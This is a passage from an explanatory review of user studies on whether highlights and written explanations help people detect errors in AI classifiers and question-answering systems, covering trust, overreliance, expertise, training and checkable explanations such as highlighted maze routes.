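Twelve people mistakenly thought that a brighter sentence contained more words related to the topic. Brightness showed how strongly the sentence supported the classifier's prediction, and one strong word could be enough. Someone with this misunderstanding could take a bright sentence with a single relevant word for a mistake and reject a correct topic. Eighteen people struggled with borderline cases, where confidence was near 50% and few sentences were highlighted, even though they most needed help there.

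Because the highlights and confidence values always appeared together, the study can't separate their effects. For example, two people said they had rejected correct topics only because the confidence value was close to 60%. Two others avoided the highlights when confidence was low because they assumed the system would highlight the wrong sentences. The interviews also depended on what people remembered and were willing to say about their reasoning.

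### Trust after meaningless highlights

An experiment that varies the quality of highlights can show whether poor ones cause people to lose trust, which interviews can't. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. The labels were 95% correct for some students and 70% correct for others. The researchers drew red boxes by hand as explanations. One group saw boxes on eyes, ears, snouts and paws, another saw boxes on background trees or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no boxes.

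The students then predicted whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new, unlabeled photographs, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups. Their percentage estimates were also significantly lower than those of the group without boxes. Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not rate the system as more accurate on either measure than students who had seen no boxes.

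The drop did not differ significantly between the 95% and 70% accurate systems, so trust seems to have fallen for both. However, with only ten people in each combination of accuracy and box type, the experiment could have missed a difference. The students could easily tell a cat from a dog, so they had seen how often the labels were right, yet the boxes still lowered their estimates of the system's accuracy.

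Participants who saw meaningless boxes saw them beside both right and wrong labels, so the boxes couldn't help them tell which labels to distrust. Nourani and colleagues measured how accurate people thought the system was, not whether they caught its errors. Losing trust probably wouldn't have affected decisions about the animals, since anyone can recognise them. A loss of trust could matter much more to a reviewer who can't easily tell whether an output is right.

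More faithful highlighting methods won't necessarily prevent this loss of trust. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) points out that even an explanation that accurately conveys a model's logic can be jarring if it doesn't match human logic.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared faithful highlights with random ones. People played a social media administrator who had to identify offensive tweets. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then the same 15 again with labels from a classifier. One classifier was right 97% of the time and another 76%. A third was trained on reversed labels and was right 3% of the time. In each tweet, the interface highlighted four words that had determined the label, four words chosen at random, or none.

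The 286 people with valid answers were in nine groups of about 32 each. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

| Classifier accuracy | Trust, no highlights | Trust, faithful highlights | Trust, random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Random highlights lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, but faithful ones did not. Both kinds lowered trust in the 97% accurate classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to reason somewhat as they do, and are disappointed when the highlights show words it picked up from statistical patterns. Highlights did not affect trust in the 3% accurate classifier, because people could see that its labels were wrong.

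The questionnaire measured trust in the whole system. Whether doubt fell on the wrong labels is easier to judge from how people changed their answers between the two rounds. These are the results for the 76% classifier, as shares of the opportunities to make each kind of change:

| Change in the second round | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the classifier's label when it was right | 33% | 27% | 19% |
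| Switched to the classifier's label when it was wrong | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Switched away from the classifier's label when it was wrong | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| Switched away from the classifier's label when it was right | 1% | 1% | 5% |

With random highlights, people switched away from wrong labels much more often, but they also switched away from right labels more often, and there were about three times as many right ones. If these switching rates apply to all 15 tweets, the average person shown random highlights would have corrected about half an extra error and introduced about half an extra one. People also made less use of the classifier when it was right, but were no less likely to adopt its wrong labels.

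Highlighting random words can't show which labels are wrong, so any success in telling wrong labels from right ones must have come from people's own judgement of the tweets. The highlights may have prompted them to reread. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable, so the figures are only suggestive.

Reviewers who say they distrust a tool may still follow it when it is wrong. With the 97% classifier, faithful highlights lowered people's trust scores, but people switched to a wrong label at 36% of opportunities, compared with 6% without highlights. The difference was statistically significant, although each person had only about one opportunity.

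### Puzzling highlights on correct outputs

Sometimes a highlight that looks wrong is good evidence. In Amazon reviews, the word "problems" predicts a positive rating because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative rating because customers expect a part to fit and mainly mention it when it doesn't. A reviewer who sees the label "positive" and a highlight on "problems" may reject a correct label.

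Explaining such highlights could make a large difference to accuracy. The earlier model was 80% accurate, and its highlights looked wrong on 60% of its wrong outputs. If an explanation cut the share of right outputs with wrong-looking highlights from 20% to 10%, accuracy after overruling would be 84% instead of 76%.

In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tried to automatically find and explain words that classifiers use in ways people find puzzling. They trained simple classifiers on reviews from five product categories and listed the words that counted most towards a positive or negative label. They then used BART, a language model from 2019, to estimate how likely each word was to convey a positive sentiment. If a classifier treated a word as positive but BART rated it very likely negative, people would probably find it puzzling. BART's estimates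 for 600 words correlated closely with people's intuitions (0.91).

Next, 300 people each judged four puzzling words. They said whether each one suggested a positive or a negative review, listed situations in which a customer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. A group of 50 had no help. The other five groups had one or two of these tools:

- a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word
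- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that used it
- common phrases containing the word, sorted into positive and negative, with sample reviews

Without help, people picked the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. They both picked the right sentiment and accepted the word as strong evidence in only a quarter of their answers. All three groups with the pie chart did significantly better on both measures. But people who saw only the pie chart rated the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no help did. Adding either reviews or phrases to the chart improved all of those ratings. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

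People understandably want to know how often a word predicts a label and why. A pie chart can show that most reviews containing "problems" are positive, and a phrase such as "without any problems" shows why.

However, the study doesn't show whether these tools would help people catch errors. The participants judged isolated words, and every word was good evidence for the sentiment the classifier had learned, so a tool that led people to accept anything highlighted would also have scored well. In a real review, "problems" might be part of "problems since", a phrase Qu and colleagues found in negative reviews. A highlight on "problems" beside a "positive" label would then be a sign of an error, and a reviewer who read a general explanation of the word could dismiss a justified doubt.

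In the example above, suppose the explanation cleared up half the odd-looking highlights on wrong outputs and half of those on right ones. Highlights would then still look odd on 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. In 100 outputs, rejecting all of these would correct 6 errors and introduce 8, for an accuracy of 78%. The list of phrases may be safer than the pie chart because it gives the reviewer both positive and negative patterns to compare with the sentence being reviewed.

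### Guessing what the model got wrong

It is difficult to work out why a highlighted passage mattered to a model, even for someone who already knows the model made a mistake. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. They told the workers that the computer was wrong and gave them the correct label. The workers then had to identify, from five options, the label the computer had chosen. The researchers had drawn the other four options at random from the classifier's other labels.

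Some workers also saw five images, produced by three methods, that showed which parts of the photograph had mattered to the classifier. In the first experiment, these workers guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those without the images. Many people had worked under both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a second experiment with separate groups and the same 200 photographs for both. The result was similar: 63% with the images and 73% without them.

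The explanations lowered people's accuracy most on two kinds of classifier mistake. When the classifier had confused an object with something that looked similar, people's accuracy in the second experiment was 66% with explanations and 84% without. When it had relied on the setting, their accuracy was 41% with explanations and 59% without. For example, it labeled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain" although the photograph had no curtain. People did slightly better with explanations when the classifier had relied on only part of the object or on a different object, but those gains were not significant.

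One possible reason is that people could do well on this task without explanations. The wrong options came from up to 1,000 categories, so choosing the option that most resembled the whole photograph would often work. An explanation that blacked out half the image or drew attention to small patches could have distracted people from that strategy. Shen and Huang also suggest that the explanation methods may be too inaccurate, use a format that doesn't suit people, or work badly when the classifier fails.

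The researchers told people in this task about the error, so no one had to detect it. People also had the correct label, which a reviewer usually has to work out. Understanding how a classifier reached a label is neither necessary nor sufficient for noticing that the label is wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether highlights help people catch errors, but it does suggest that marking the important parts of an input doesn't reliably help people understand a mistake.

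### When a written reason replaces a highlight

If people struggle to work out why a passage matters, one remedy is to tell them. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested this in content moderation. Posts often imply offence without stating it in any particular word, so there may be nothing useful to highlight. The explanations in *BIASX* name the group a post targets and describe the stereotype it implies. If a post only appears harmful, they explain that it is harmless, for instance because it uses profanity without prejudice.

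The researchers recruited 454 people to moderate 30 social media posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic in a way that people could miss, and ten seemed toxic but were harmless. People chose between four levels of response, from allowing the post to blocking it. One group of participants saw no explanations, a second saw only the name of the group a post targeted, a third saw explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and a fourth saw explanations that two of the researchers had written.

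Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the hard toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the posts that only seemed toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts, but the averages in the paper's chart imply that they lowered it by about 2 points on the posts that only seemed toxic and made no difference overall.

GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only 60% of the hard toxic posts. Two examples show what this meant for moderators:

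| Post | GPT-3.5's explanation | Caught with no explanation | Caught with GPT-3.5 | Caught with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a transgender woman is "still a man" | Correctly identified the prejudice | 39.7% | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Joke implying that people in Alabama marry their relatives | Described it as a joke about two unrelated websites | 55.4% | 39.8% | 60.0% |

In the first case, the model's explanation helped about as much as the experts' did. In the second, it led people to miss a post that most of them would have caught on their own. The wrong explanation made the post seem innocent rather than suspicious, much as a misleading highlight does.

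The experts' explanations were correct for every post, so people could improve by believing whatever they read. The study can't show whether well-written reasons would help moderators reject a wrong output, because the experts never wrote reasons supporting one. Newer models should at least be wrong less often. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was correct on 80% of the hard toxic posts.

People who saw only a target, such as "women", were in a similar position to readers who see a highlight with no explanation. They took about four seconds longer per post than the group given no explanation, roughly the same increase as for people given full explanations. But their overall accuracy was no higher, and 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those given full explanations. Zhang and colleagues think people spent the extra time thinking, since they had only one or two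 words to read. Seeing only the target may have left them to work out what, if anything, was wrong with a post.

### When explanations contradict each other

When two explanations disagree, people might think harder, or they might just be unable to decide. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write two kinds of explanation for claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false. One kind was based on the claim's wording, such as whether it used emotional language, and the other on who had said it and in what context. An emotional claim from a reliable speaker could therefore seem false in the first explanation and true in the second.

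In the first study, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. They did not see GPT-4o's overall verdict, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the explanations alone.

| Explanations shown | Accuracy | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Wording only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Speaker and context only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
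| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People with conflicting explanations were significantly less accurate than people with one explanation, and not significantly more accurate than people with none. Yet they gave their explanations significantly higher usefulness ratings than people with one explanation did, perhaps because they liked seeing both sides.

The second study had 231 participants and added political claims. People saw the explanations one at a time and judged the claim after each. When the second explanation contradicted the first, accuracy was between 22% and 35%, depending on the topic and the order. Guessing would have given about 50%, so confusion alone can't easily explain these scores. Many people must have followed the explanation that pointed to the wrong answer. People with no explanations scored 48% on COVID-19 claims and 56% on political ones, but Gong and colleagues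 left this group out of their statistical tests.

Participants described several ways of dealing with conflicting explanations. Some picked out whatever supported their first impression. Others looked for gaps in both arguments or decided that the speaker's record mattered more than the wording. A few could not resolve the conflict, including one who said the explanations "made it difficult for me to make a decision". Gong and colleagues checked whether people in the first study stuck to their original answers more after conflicting explanations than after other explanations, but found no strong evidence of this.

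Knowing about a conflict doesn't tell people which side is right, as with the highlights for both labels that Bansal and colleagues tested. Nor is conflict a dependable sign that the model has made a mistake. When Gong and colleagues were preparing their materials, GPT-4o's overall verdict was right on 87% of the claims where its explanations conflicted and only 44% of those where they agreed. That pattern may be peculiar to this set of claims, but a reviewer who treated conflict as a warning here would have doubted the more reliable verdicts and trusted those that were mostly wrong.

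## Why reviewers often overlook wrong highlights

People can only distrust a wrong highlight if they notice it. Suppose the hotel review is wrongly labelled "negative" and the highlight is on "Posted from my phone". For the highlight to make the employee reject the label, she has to look at the highlighted phrase, recognise that it has nothing to do with whether the guest was happy, doubt the label, and be willing to overrule the classifier.

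In an invented example, the reviewer completes each of the four steps 80% of the time when she has completed the earlier ones. The highlight then leads her to reject 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the wrong labels that have such a highlight. If she looks at only half of the highlights, this falls to 26%, and it would rise only to 50% even if she never failed at the other steps. She may catch other errors just by reading the review.

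No experiment described here measured all four steps in the same people, but decision times, comments and changed answers give some idea of which steps people fail at.

### How long people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, but changed their question when they saw how little time people spent on the explanations.

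The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 Portuguese university students. For each student, they read a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was a script in one round of the study and a deliberately weakened linear classifier in the other, and it was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some people saw no explanation. Others saw which facts had counted most, shown as red and green highlights on the table, a bar chart or a written text.

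People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In the second round, which introduced the bar charts and texts, the researchers gave one explanation a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. That figure probably exaggerates how careless people were, because the researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so people had little reason to read on.

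People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This saves effort, but it means reviewers pay the least attention to a highlight when they and the model have made the same mistake. People abandoned their first answer after the AI had agreed with it in only 0.68% of cases. An employee who had misread the hotel review as a complaint would probably accept the label "negative" without thinking much about the yellow highlights.

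When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The format of the explanation made a large difference:

| Explanation | Time on final choice, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
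| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The estimates for switching are imprecise, with an interval of about 2 to 22 for text. All three formats presented the same kind of information, so the longer ones seem to have persuaded people more without giving them better reasons. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. So getting reviewers to spend longer on an explanation is not enough to make them catch errors.

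On average, skimming did little harm to people's accuracy, which rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones, close to the AI's 73%. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because people decided easy cases quickly. Reviewers who get results like these have little reason to read explanations more carefully, though they would need to do so to catch the AI's mistakes.

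### Baseless reasons that sound plausible

Even a reviewer who reads an explanation may not realise it is bad. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which people received explanations unrelated to how the AI had reached its answers. The 80 participants judged whether songs had finished first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, an annual competition between countries. Each person got ten songs from 1980 to 1998, with the lyrics and 20 seconds of audio for each.

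After choosing, participants saw predictions from an AI that had supposedly learned from artists' names, countries and lyrics. No such AI existed, and the software made half the predictions wrong. Half the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. The researchers had picked a random line of the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. This is similar to highlighting an arbitrary sentence and then adding a justification.

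Some explanations contained a clue that they were baseless. One mentioned the singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's upbeat tempo, which an AI couldn't have known from lyrics. No participant pointed this out. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to judge, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Two people listed the melody or the instruments among the things the AI based its answers on, apparently because they believed the explanations.

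The explanations did little harm, however, because people rarely followed the AI. Those who saw explanations and those who didn't both switched to its answer in about 8% of disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the rate was 7% with explanations and 9% without them, and the study found no statistically significant differences. People who saw explanations gave the AI somewhat higher trust scores, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

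The Eurovision study is therefore evidence that people can fail to spot baseless reasons, but not that these reasons worsen their decisions. Spillner and colleagues suggest that choosing first may have made people attached to their choice. That can't be the whole explanation, since people in the later study also chose first but switched in 43% of disagreements.

### Seeing a bad highlight and following the model anyway

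Some people notice that a highlight is wrong and still accept the output. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people recruited online to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most also saw a prediction from an image network that was about as accurate as human guessers. The researchers randomly assigned about 83 people to each version of the task.

Three versions added a coloured map of the areas that had supposedly influenced the prediction. One group saw maps from the network that made the predictions. These maps mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose. Another group saw maps from a flawed network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, so they often marked the background as well as the face. A third group saw maps with coloured areas placed at random near the edge of the picture. The predictions came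 from the same good network in every version, so only the quality of the maps varied. All three groups got a short guide to the maps and were told to consider them.

| What people saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and sound map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and map from flawed network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
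| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing a prediction made people more accurate, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. People rated even the random maps as fairly reasonable. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the prediction. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, even for photographs where the prediction was poor. But the estimates are uncertain enough that random maps could have moved guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the prediction, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial loss of trust.

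Some participants recognised that the maps were bad. One, who had seen maps from the flawed network, called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another, who had seen random maps, said the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right. This person judged the maps correctly but didn't conclude that the predictions were suspect.

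That decision was sensible in this experiment because the random maps looked just as bad beside good predictions as beside poor ones, so they couldn't help reviewers tell the two apart. Checking whether the predicted age seemed right for the face worked better. A reviewer who can judge the output directly has good reason to give that judgement more weight than an odd highlight. The experiment didn't test highlights that look wrong mainly when the output is wrong.

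People may also be more likely to draw the conclusion when researchers ask them about the model, as in the husky study and Nourani and colleagues' experiment with meaningless boxes. Chu's participants only had to guess an age, so they could have a lower opinion of the model and still use its estimate.

### Biased predictions in hospital cases

Clinicians might take more care than online volunteers because their work involves real patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a deliberately biased AI. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

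Each clinician was to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Another six came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations highlighted parts of a medical image, and for the biased model they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis.

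| AI predictions | Explanations | Change in accuracy from the cases without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | No | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased | Yes | About −9 percentage points |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, about a fifth, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians were still clearly less accurate with the biased AI and its explanations than with no AI.

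These averages don't show at which step clinicians went wrong. Some may have ignored the marks, while others may have seen them but not realised they were in the wrong place. Recognising that a marked area of a medical image is irrelevant to heart failure takes specialised knowledge, whereas anyone can see that a wall is irrelevant to a person's age. A clinician may also assume that the software has found something she can't see. Still others may have noticed the problem but accepted the prediction because it seemed to fit the patient's symptoms.

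The clinicians were judging written cases in a survey, so they may have taken less care than they would with a patient, or more, because they had no other patients waiting. The result still gives little reason to expect that professional training alone will make people act on irrelevant highlights.

### Journalists and crowd workers

Expertise may still help, despite the clinicians' results. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists. Participants rated how truthful eight news items were, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made two of its ratings wrong, calling one true story fake and one fake story true. They chose clear-cut stories for these two ratings so that the mistakes would be easier to notice.

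One group saw only the AI's rating. Another also saw a readability score and highlights the researchers had made by hand, yellow for evidence about truthfulness and blue-green for emotional language. A third saw a short written explanation instead.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Both groups followed its two wrong ratings less than the others, and the journalists followed those two less than the crowd workers did. But on those two items, both groups' own ratings became less accurate after they saw the AI's.

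The journalists' advantage probably came mostly from knowing more about the news, since they were already much more accurate before they saw any AI rating. An expert who has worked out the right answer can reject a wrong one without noticing anything odd about the highlight. The study offers little evidence that journalists were better at judging highlights, since only seven to ten of them saw each version and their accuracy didn't depend on which one they saw. Because the researchers chose the highlights themselves, the study also doesn't test how experts respond to obviously irrelevant ones.

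This may help explain why the clinicians did worse, even though they were also experts. The cases were hard enough that the biased predictions often changed their answers. Expertise protects reviewers best when they can answer confidently on their own, and they have little need for highlights in those cases.

The benefits of experience with AI are less clear. In the study of university students, people with AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 32% of the time, compared with 40% for people without it. They also switched less often when the AI was right, 47% of the time compared with 51%. Spillner and colleagues ask whether experienced people were better at interpreting the explanations or just more sceptical. The figures suggest that both are partly true, but the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

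### Can practice help?

One obvious way to help people act on bad highlights is to train them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI was a version of BERT, and LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction. People first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and highlights, and then made a final decision.

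Every participant judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, but participants weren't told this. In the middle eight reviews, 177 participants practised "debugging" the AI by correcting the colours of highlighted words and saying whether the AI's answer was right. After each of these reviews, they learned whether the answer had been right and which highlights they had failed to correct. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, with no feedback.

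The practice should have made people more willing to switch when the AI was right and more willing to keep their own answer when it was wrong. Neither happened:

| People who practised | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement rate | 68% | 66% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
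| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After practising, people relied on the AI less overall and became slightly worse at resisting its mistakes, but only the drop in accuracy was statistically significant. The order of the practice reviews made no significant difference, although the drop in reliance was most visible among people who saw the AI's mistakes first. Their rate of switching to right answers fell from 43% to 29%.

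He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off relying on it. That is plausible, but the practice may not have caused the decline, because they found no significant differences in how reliance changed across all the groups, including the one that had no practice. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so some may have got tired.

The practice may also have failed to help because half of the AI's answers in it were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. Anyone who used the practice to judge how often the AI was wrong would have doubted it too much afterwards. People needed to learn to trust the AI more, because even before practising they thought it was wrong on about four reviews in ten.

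The practice also gave people no reason to treat a bad highlight as a sign of a wrong answer. The researchers had balanced the eight reviews so that highlights were equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful whether the AI was right or wrong, because they wanted to teach people that neither the answers nor the highlights were always reliable. The feedback on individual words compared the highlights with written guidelines for spotting fake reviews. People could learn from it which words ought to matter, but not whether a bad highlight made the AI's answer more likely to be wrong.

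Training might work better if the practice examples had the same error rate as the real task and showed how often highlights look wrong when the output is correct and when it isn't. Practice with feedback seemed to help people in the visual search experiment by Moher and colleagues, but they could learn a simple rule about where to look. A reviewer has to learn what an odd highlight indicates about a particular output.

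## When a highlight makes an answer quick to check

A reviewer who sees an odd highlight has to work out what it means for the output, but she has much less to work out if the highlight lets her check the output directly. Suppose the hotel asks a program how long the guest waited for breakfast. The program answers "fourteen minutes" and highlights "We waited forty minutes for breakfast". The employee reads that one sentence, sees that the answer is wrong, and rejects it. She doesn't need to know whether the sentence influenced the program, because it is the guest's own statement of how long the wait was.

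When the same highlight appears beside the label "negative", it shows at best what the classifier relied on, and the employee still has to read the rest of the review to check the label.

A highlight's faithfulness therefore matters little for checking an answer. Readers may get no help from a faithful highlight, and they may be able to refute the answer with just a passage that the model never used.

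### When people bother to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes almost no effort. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, she may well accept the answer unchecked.

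They think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, for instance, people could easily judge the reviews without help, and the written arguments about law school questions took a lot of effort to follow.

The argument can be put as a rough formula. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, k the chance that checking exposes the error if there is one, B the benefit of catching an error, and c the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile when

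q × k × B > c

Suppose one answer in five is wrong and catching an error is worth 50 cents. If checking exposes every error, each check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If checking exposes only half of the errors, the limit is 5 cents. People don't do this calculation, but it shows what a designer can change. A highlight can reduce the effort of checking, make checking more likely to expose an error, or both.

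### Routes that cross a wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route to it highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

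In the first study, half of the 340 participants worked on easy (10 × 10 squares) and medium (25 × 25) mazes, and the other half worked on hard mazes (50 × 50). The paper reports the differences as estimates from a statistical model. These appear to be in log-odds, where zero means no difference.

| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance with a highlighted route | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
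| Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The reduction was clearly different from zero only on hard mazes. If the scale is log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong exit on these mazes were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted route as with it. In an exploratory analysis, people with the highlighted route were also more accurate overall on these mazes.

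On a hard maze, people have to follow many paths to dead ends to find the exit, but they can check a highlighted route by following one line and looking for a wall. On an easy maze, they can find the exit almost as quickly as they can check the route. They also accepted far fewer wrong exits on easy mazes to begin with, so the highlight had few errors to prevent. The interval for easy mazes is wide, though, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

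A second study is better evidence that effort was the reason. Some people got the same kind of route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") instead of a line. The list had enough information to find the illegal move, but they had to trace it through the maze step by step. They accepted an estimated 1.63 more wrong exits than people with highlighted routes, on both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people who saw no route.

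In a study of 114 people working on hard mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In another study, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to see the route as well as the suggested exit. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

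Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version that made the errors obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. Each received three wrong suggestions, so this is only about 45 decisions, but it suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they know it is wrong. Real software could seldom offer this kind of highlight, because a program that could detect the illegal move could also reject the route without showing it to anyone.

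Even the ordinary highlighted route is unusually good evidence, because an unbroken route to an exit proves that the answer is right, and every wrong answer came with a route that crossed a wall. The highlights had the highest possible diagnostic value, 100 percentage points. Participants had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their theory may not extend to highlights on phrases or parts of an image, which they say give incomplete information about a model. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and suggests building some.

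In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern. Explanations that showed which input features counted towards a prediction reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how hard the answer is to check, which can differ from how hard it is to find. A hard maze is slow to solve but quick to check once the route is marked. With a list of influential features, a person still has to judge whether those features should have led to that prediction. On a hard decision she may not know, and the list doesn't help her find out.

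### Marking the steps from question to answer

Like the path through a hard maze, the sentence that answers a factual question about a text can take longer to find than to check. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) introduces a type of explanation for such questions that breaks the answer into steps a reader can test. It marks the sentence that contains the answer, then links phrases in the question to phrases in that sentence that refer to the same thing. The reader can then check whether the sentence, with those links, implies the answer.

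In one of their examples, the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. According to the passage, Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the film, and Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel it is based on. If a system answered "Diana Wynne Jones", an explanation in this style would have to link "the film" in the question to "the novel" in the passage, and a reader could see that these are different things.

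To test the idea, Lamm and colleagues had 354 untrained people each judge about 41 answers from a set of 100, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the question, the passage and the highlighted answer. One group also saw the sentence containing the answer highlighted, and another saw that sentence plus the links between phrases. The answers came from a question-answering model and its test data, but the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a model that reasoned in this way.

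| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (error detection) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 90.4% | About 44.6% |
| Sentence highlighted | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| Sentence and links highlighted | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The 44.6% figure is calculated from the group's overall accuracy. Showing the links and the highlighted sentence together raised error detection by about 5 percentage points over the passage alone, and the statistical analysis supports a real improvement. Highlighting the sentence without the links raised it by about half as much, with weaker statistical support. The effect on right answers is less clear. Average accuracy was almost identical for people with links and people with only the passage, but people with links were significantly less accurate in the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for differences between people and questions.

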